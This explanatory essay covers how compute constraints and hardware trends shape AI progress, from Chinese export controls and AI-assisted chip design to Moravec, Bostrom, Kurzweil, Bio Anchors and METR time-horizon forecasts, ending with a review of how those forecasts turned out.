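American export controls limit the chips that Chinese laboratories can buy. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that the shortage of compute makes it harder for Chinese laboratories to run experiments.

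Some Chinese companies have rented NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres, and the United States now restricts this too. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses those chips entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). In the formula, a 79 per cent cut in research compute halves the speed of research if the staff stays the same. Moonshot's expectation is therefore plausible if the overseas chips supply about four-fifths of its research compute, or if research speed depends more on compute than the exponent of 0.45 implies.

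The reported delay is weak evidence for the formula. The report relied on unnamed sources, the delay is a forecast, and a company hurt by export controls has reason to emphasise the damage. Having fewer chips can also delay a release by making the final training run take longer, even if research continues at the same speed.

The progress Chinese laboratories have already made is also hard to interpret, because they don't have to discover every new method themselves. OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024 was about 35 times MiniMax's in 2025. According to the formula, MiniMax would discover new methods at a fifth of OpenAI's speed if the two had equal staff. But Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's finding that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A laboratory with few chips can stay fairly close to the leaders this way, so its progress is weak evidence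 of how fast the leaders would move if they had few chips too.

### AI that improves chips and their software

Some AI research produces faster chips, or makes existing chips do more. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google used reinforcement learning to train a system to arrange the large blocks of circuitry on a chip. In under six hours, it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers, who could take months. Google has used it for several generations of its TPUs.

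Other chip designers disputed the comparison. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reported in 2023 that established methods generally did better than Google's system in their tests. Google's researchers replied that the critics had skipped the system's initial training on other chips and given it far less computing power. Layout is also only one stage of chip design, so saving months on it does not bring the finished chip forward by the same amount.

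Software improvements reach users sooner than new chips do because they work on chips already in place. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a 23 per cent faster version of one of the matrix multiplication programs used to train Gemini, and this shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. In an arithmetic circuit, it found unnecessary bits, and Google included the simplified version in a forthcoming TPU.

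These gains were small compared with ordinary hardware progress. The price-performance of chips improves by 49 per cent a year, or 1 per cent about every nine days. The gains from such work are probably larger now, because models have become much better at programming since 2025. But a 1 per cent saving in training time required a 23 per cent improvement in the program, because the program was only a small part of the training job.

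## Forecasting AI capability from hardware trends

Computer hardware has improved more steadily than AI, so forecasters have long used the price and speed of computers to predict when future AI will arrive. Earlier forecasters estimated how much computation a human brain does and calculated when a machine would match it. More recent forecasters measure how AI's abilities have grown with compute, and project what will happen if compute keeps growing or slows down.

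### When computers match the brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions per second.

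The fastest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of this, but Moravec doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense only when their computers cost about $1,000. The computing power that $1,000 could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Extending the trend suggested that $1,000 would buy enough computing power in the 2020s, but in *Rise of the Robots* Moravec expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

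Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used supercomputers instead and counted signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and each synapse carries about 100 signals per second of 5 bits each. Multiplied together, these give roughly 10^17 operations per second. Bostrom took this as the upper limit and Moravec's 10^14 as the lower one, since many neurons seem to do redundant work. The date then follows from

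years to wait = doubling time × log₂(speed needed / speed available)

In December 1997 the fastest computer did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second.

| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | Early 2004 | Early 2007 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | Early 2014 | Early 2022 |

Bostrom gave slightly later dates, 2004 to 2008 for the low estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the high one. Changing the brain estimate by a factor of 1,000 moves the date by ten doublings, or only 10 to 15 years. Very rough knowledge of the brain is therefore enough for forecasts of this kind, as long as computers keep improving at the assumed rate.

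The inventor Ray Kurzweil assumed that the rate of hardware improvement would rise. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another technology to take over, as integrated circuits had replaced separate transistors. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his later book *The Singularity Is Near*, estimates that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second and predicts that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023.

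Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029, for an AI that can do everything a person can, and 2045, for the "Singularity", when people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines (*Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). According to the reconstruction in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he bases the 2045 date on hardware. He expects $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26, equal to all living human brains combined, by the mid-2040s. That would require speed per dollar to double about every five months.

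### From running a brain to training one

These estimates cover the computation needed to run a mind, but a neural network also needs computation to learn. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation training would take in a 2020 report known as "Bio Anchors".

One of the biological anchors is the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so estimates of 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second for the brain give totals of 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. Training runs have since crossed this whole range. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, and neither matched people at everything. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, which may be why this anchor is too low.

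Cotra's main anchors are based on network size. According to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra assumed that a human-level model would need 10^16 FLOP/s to run. At about 10 FLOP per parameter, it would have 10^15 parameters, and Cotra then used scaling laws to estimate the computation needed to train it. Under the later Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training would take about 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP. This rule makes training data grow in proportion to model size, so multiplying the brain estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s by 1,000 would multiply the training computation by a million.

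The requirement also depends on how long a model must act before it learns whether it did well, and Cotra considered periods from seconds to years. The highest anchor was the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors, then projected how fast higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would close the gap between available and required computation. According to Astral Codex Ten, this gave a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

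### Objections to brain comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, rejected the method altogether, arguing that evolution and engineers use computation in different ways, so the number of operations in a brain may be far from the number an AI needs. The same objection applies to individual steps in Cotra's report. Cotra estimated that technology was about 300 times worse than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects that most of these comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020.

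Defenders can reply that brains at least show how much computation is enough, given a good design, and that fast growth in computation makes even large errors in the estimate tolerable. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, argues that the extreme anchors roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, would barely have changed the forecast. But errors in the estimate matter much more if growth slows before anyone reaches the required amount of computation.

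An older objection is that faster hardware doesn't help without the right methods. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec answers that the methods seemed to appear as the hardware improved. At a million instructions per second, vision programs could track a white line, and at a hundred million they could follow a road. Programs that learned to read unusual typefaces from examples also appeared at about a hundred million, replacing programs that used hand-built rules.

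Bostrom thought a machine could learn as a child does, from cameras, microphones and conversation, using perhaps only two or three learning rules. He doubted that back-propagation would be one of them because, he said, it worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons and "doesn't scale well". Nearly all of today's leading models are trained with it. Bostrom was right that learning on fast hardware would work but wrong about the method, so a hardware forecast can be correct even when nobody knows which algorithm will succeed. Such a forecast still can't predict how long capability will lag behind hardware, which was about five years for the graphics cards of 2007. Even Kurzweil, in Edge's *The Singularity*, conceded that the software was more controversial than the hardware.

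### Forecasts from the growth of compute

Cotra treated improvements in chips and algorithms as trends that continue by themselves. Tom Davidson's compute-centred model of 2023 kept the training requirement but made the trends depend on AI. In his model, AI can do some tasks before it can do all of them, and the share it can do rises with effective compute. Once AI does part of the research on chips and algorithms, both improve faster. That raises effective compute further, and AI takes over more of the research. Adding this loop moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. The model still relies on a guess at the training requirement, which nobody can check before such an AI exists.

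*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) avoids that guess by using a quantity METR already measures. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their derivation starts with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

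dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. In the second, experiments improve algorithms, and β describes how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, the result is

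growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 per cent and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant because the time horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve that of the time horizon. For OpenAI, the two had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year, which is a doubling every seven months. If compute growth fell to 1.8-fold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon would double every 14 months.

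Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon within the groups they compared, or 95 per cent after an adjustment for models with too little data for their size. They estimate ε at 0.454, so ten times the compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. But they tested only two families, estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and saw signs that the gains level off at the top of the range.

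For the forecast, they used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They compared the result with a simple continuation of the old trend:

| Task length | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |
| One week, if gains from compute diminish | 50% | 7 years |

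Harder milestones slip further because models have to cover more of the distance after the slowdown begins.

The most questionable assumption is that only experiments improve algorithms. Allowing for human researchers changes little. If their numbers kept growing while compute growth halved, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50. AI systems that do research could make a much bigger difference, but the model is designed to exclude the possibility that they sharply accelerate progress without more chips. METR has tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, this exclusion already makes the model underestimate the pace of progress.

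The constant ratio between the two growth rates is also in doubt. Epoch AI found that the time horizon began to grow 40 per cent faster in October 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, although growth in training compute did not speed up to match. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 14 hours at its release in early 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.6 doublings from there. At one doubling every seven months, models would reach a one-month time horizon in early 2028, and at the faster rate in the summer of 2027. Even if the doubling time had immediately lengthened to 14 months, they would reach it in 2030, three years before the date in the slowdown forecast. The 14-hour estimate is imprecise, because the longest task in METR's test takes a person only 30 hours.

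### The AI Futures Project's model

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. The group's current model also links the time horizon to effective compute, but in that model research depends on AI labour as well as on people and experiments. The group extrapolates the time horizon to the point where AI can do all of a laboratory's programming, then models how AI takes over choosing experiments too.

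In this model, compute is used for training runs, experiments and running AI workers. Slower growth in the supply of chips limits all three, but better algorithms can still get more work from each chip. A slowdown therefore delays progress less than in the model of Whitfill and colleagues if AI can already do much of the research, and by a similar amount if it can't.

The dates also depend on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. Many forecasters expect it to take less, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A commenter on Todd's article disagrees because a junior programmer who can finish a project of several weeks is not necessarily ready to direct work on a program with a million lines of code.

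In spring 2026, Todd estimated that AI researchers had become about 1.6 times as productive, making research 1.2 times as fast. The AI Futures model, using the median settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, projected that rapid acceleration would begin about two years from that point.

### The hardware overhang argument

Moravec and Cotra mostly expected hardware to be the last thing AI needed. If a method is missing instead, chips keep accumulating while researchers look for it. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* asks whether someone might discover AI's "secret sauce" when the computing power to run a human mind is already cheap and plentiful. The new method could then run immediately on many existing computers, and AI would go from weak to very powerful with little warning. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a related point, which *Superintelligence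 6*, a discussion of the book, summarises as the possibility of enlarging a project by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

Todd estimates that one H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, and that the world's chips could do the work of about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. If a new training method made these models as capable as skilled office workers without increasing the computation each one needs, companies could put tens of millions of them to work on existing chips.

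But the leading laboratories already use roughly half of these chips that are in operation, and other customers use much of the rest. Anyone with a new method would have to take chips away from work that earns money, or outbid the people doing it. According to Todd, rental prices had typically fallen by about 30 per cent a year but rose 30 per cent in four months in early 2026, which suggests that there was little spare capacity. *Superintelligence 6* adds that the field has probably used up its hardware overhang already, and that an overhang can give only a single jump anyway.

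Two features of AI research also make a sudden jump less likely. Researchers often need large experiments to find out whether a method works, so methods and hardware tend to advance together. A truly unfamiliar method might also run badly on chips designed for today's neural networks.

The closest historical example of a hardware overhang is the graphics card. By 2007, a few thousand dollars' worth of cards could have trained the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. That network's error rate was about two-fifths lower than the runner-up's, which is the kind of jump the overhang argument predicts. Error rates kept falling over the next three years, but with better hardware and deeper networks, so the later progress did not come only from chips that were available in 2012.

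A deliberate pause could create a new overhang. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines OpenAI's suggestion that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss. If companies kept improving their algorithms during the pause, a company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the algorithms, could catch up very quickly. Moving chips from research to other uses has the same weakness, because companies could move them back.

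For example, suppose a limit holds for two years while a laboratory's computing capacity quadruples and its algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The first training run afterwards could use 16 times as much compute with methods 9 times as efficient, a 144-fold jump in effective compute. That jump would only return the laboratory to the old trend. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They still support the limit, but would prefer one that also restricts algorithmic progress.

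### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 buys 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s | About 9 × 10^13 16-bit operations per second in late 2025 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The fastest computer reaches 10^14 operations per second by 2008 | Roadrunner sustained 10^15 in June 2008 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second around 2023 | About a hundredth of that in late 2025 |
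| Cotra, 2020 | Algorithmic efficiency grows about 1.3× a year | About 3× a year |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | A one-month time horizon in 2029, or 2033 with a slowdown | Ahead of both paths in early 2026 |

The 1998 hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. The price-performance of AI chips in late 2025 was within about 10 per cent of Moravec's target, though an operation on an AI chip is not quite equivalent to a general instruction. Supercomputer speed doubled about every 13 months from 1997 to Roadrunner, which is within the range Bostrom forecast. Kurzweil was too optimistic because he expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, and it did not. If price-performance keeps improving at the recent rate of 49 per cent a year, $1,000 will buy 10^16 operations per second around 2037. Moravec briefly doubted his own forecast. Grace (2015) reports that in 2009 he expected the remaining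 gap to take another 20 or 30 years because costs were falling more slowly, but found that hardware prices were still in line with his earlier estimates.

Moravec's larger errors were about how much people would spend on computers. In 1974 he put the brain at 10^12 operations per second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, but nobody funded it. By 1998 he had made the opposite error and assumed that AI would have to wait for $1,000 machines, whereas laboratories now train models on hardware worth billions. The cost makes sense because a company can copy a trained model for millions of users. Moravec foresaw the copying, and even suggested that supercomputers might do the training, but he didn't conclude that an expensive computer could then pay for itself.

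Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and chip prices fairly accurately, according to Astral Codex Ten, which relies on a 2025 review by John Crox. They ignored the growth in the length of training runs, about 1.4-fold a year, and expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Even if everything else were correct, these two errors would lower the forecast growth of effective compute from 10.7-fold to 3.3-fold a year, so an increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take 23 years instead of 12. The error about algorithms accounts for about 70 per cent of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

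Cotra had warned that she had studied algorithmic efficiency less than any other part of the forecast. Her main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks and found that the compute needed to match the 2012 ImageNet winner had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra used a lower rate because she reasoned that researchers can optimise a narrow benchmark more easily than general ability. But efficiency turned out to improve faster at the frontier, where there was more left to discover, than on an old, easy task.

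When Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI. This shows how much the inputs mattered, but it is too early to tell whether the model is right. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues that estimating the compute requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Growth rates from 2020 to 2025 can't settle that dispute, but they can show that the forecast was overconfident, because Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of a date as early as many forecasters now expect.

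Forecasts of specific results have also mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

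Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them that its AI agents had found.

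Chips explain little of these misses, because growth in training compute did not accelerate over the period. Todd says that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and that many of his own forecasts assumed something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. One surprise about methods can therefore explain many of the misses, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses would be.

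*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. It describes a very fast takeoff, which its authors considered the most likely course of events, though their median date was later. Todd cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as quickly as in the scenario. Revenue has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.
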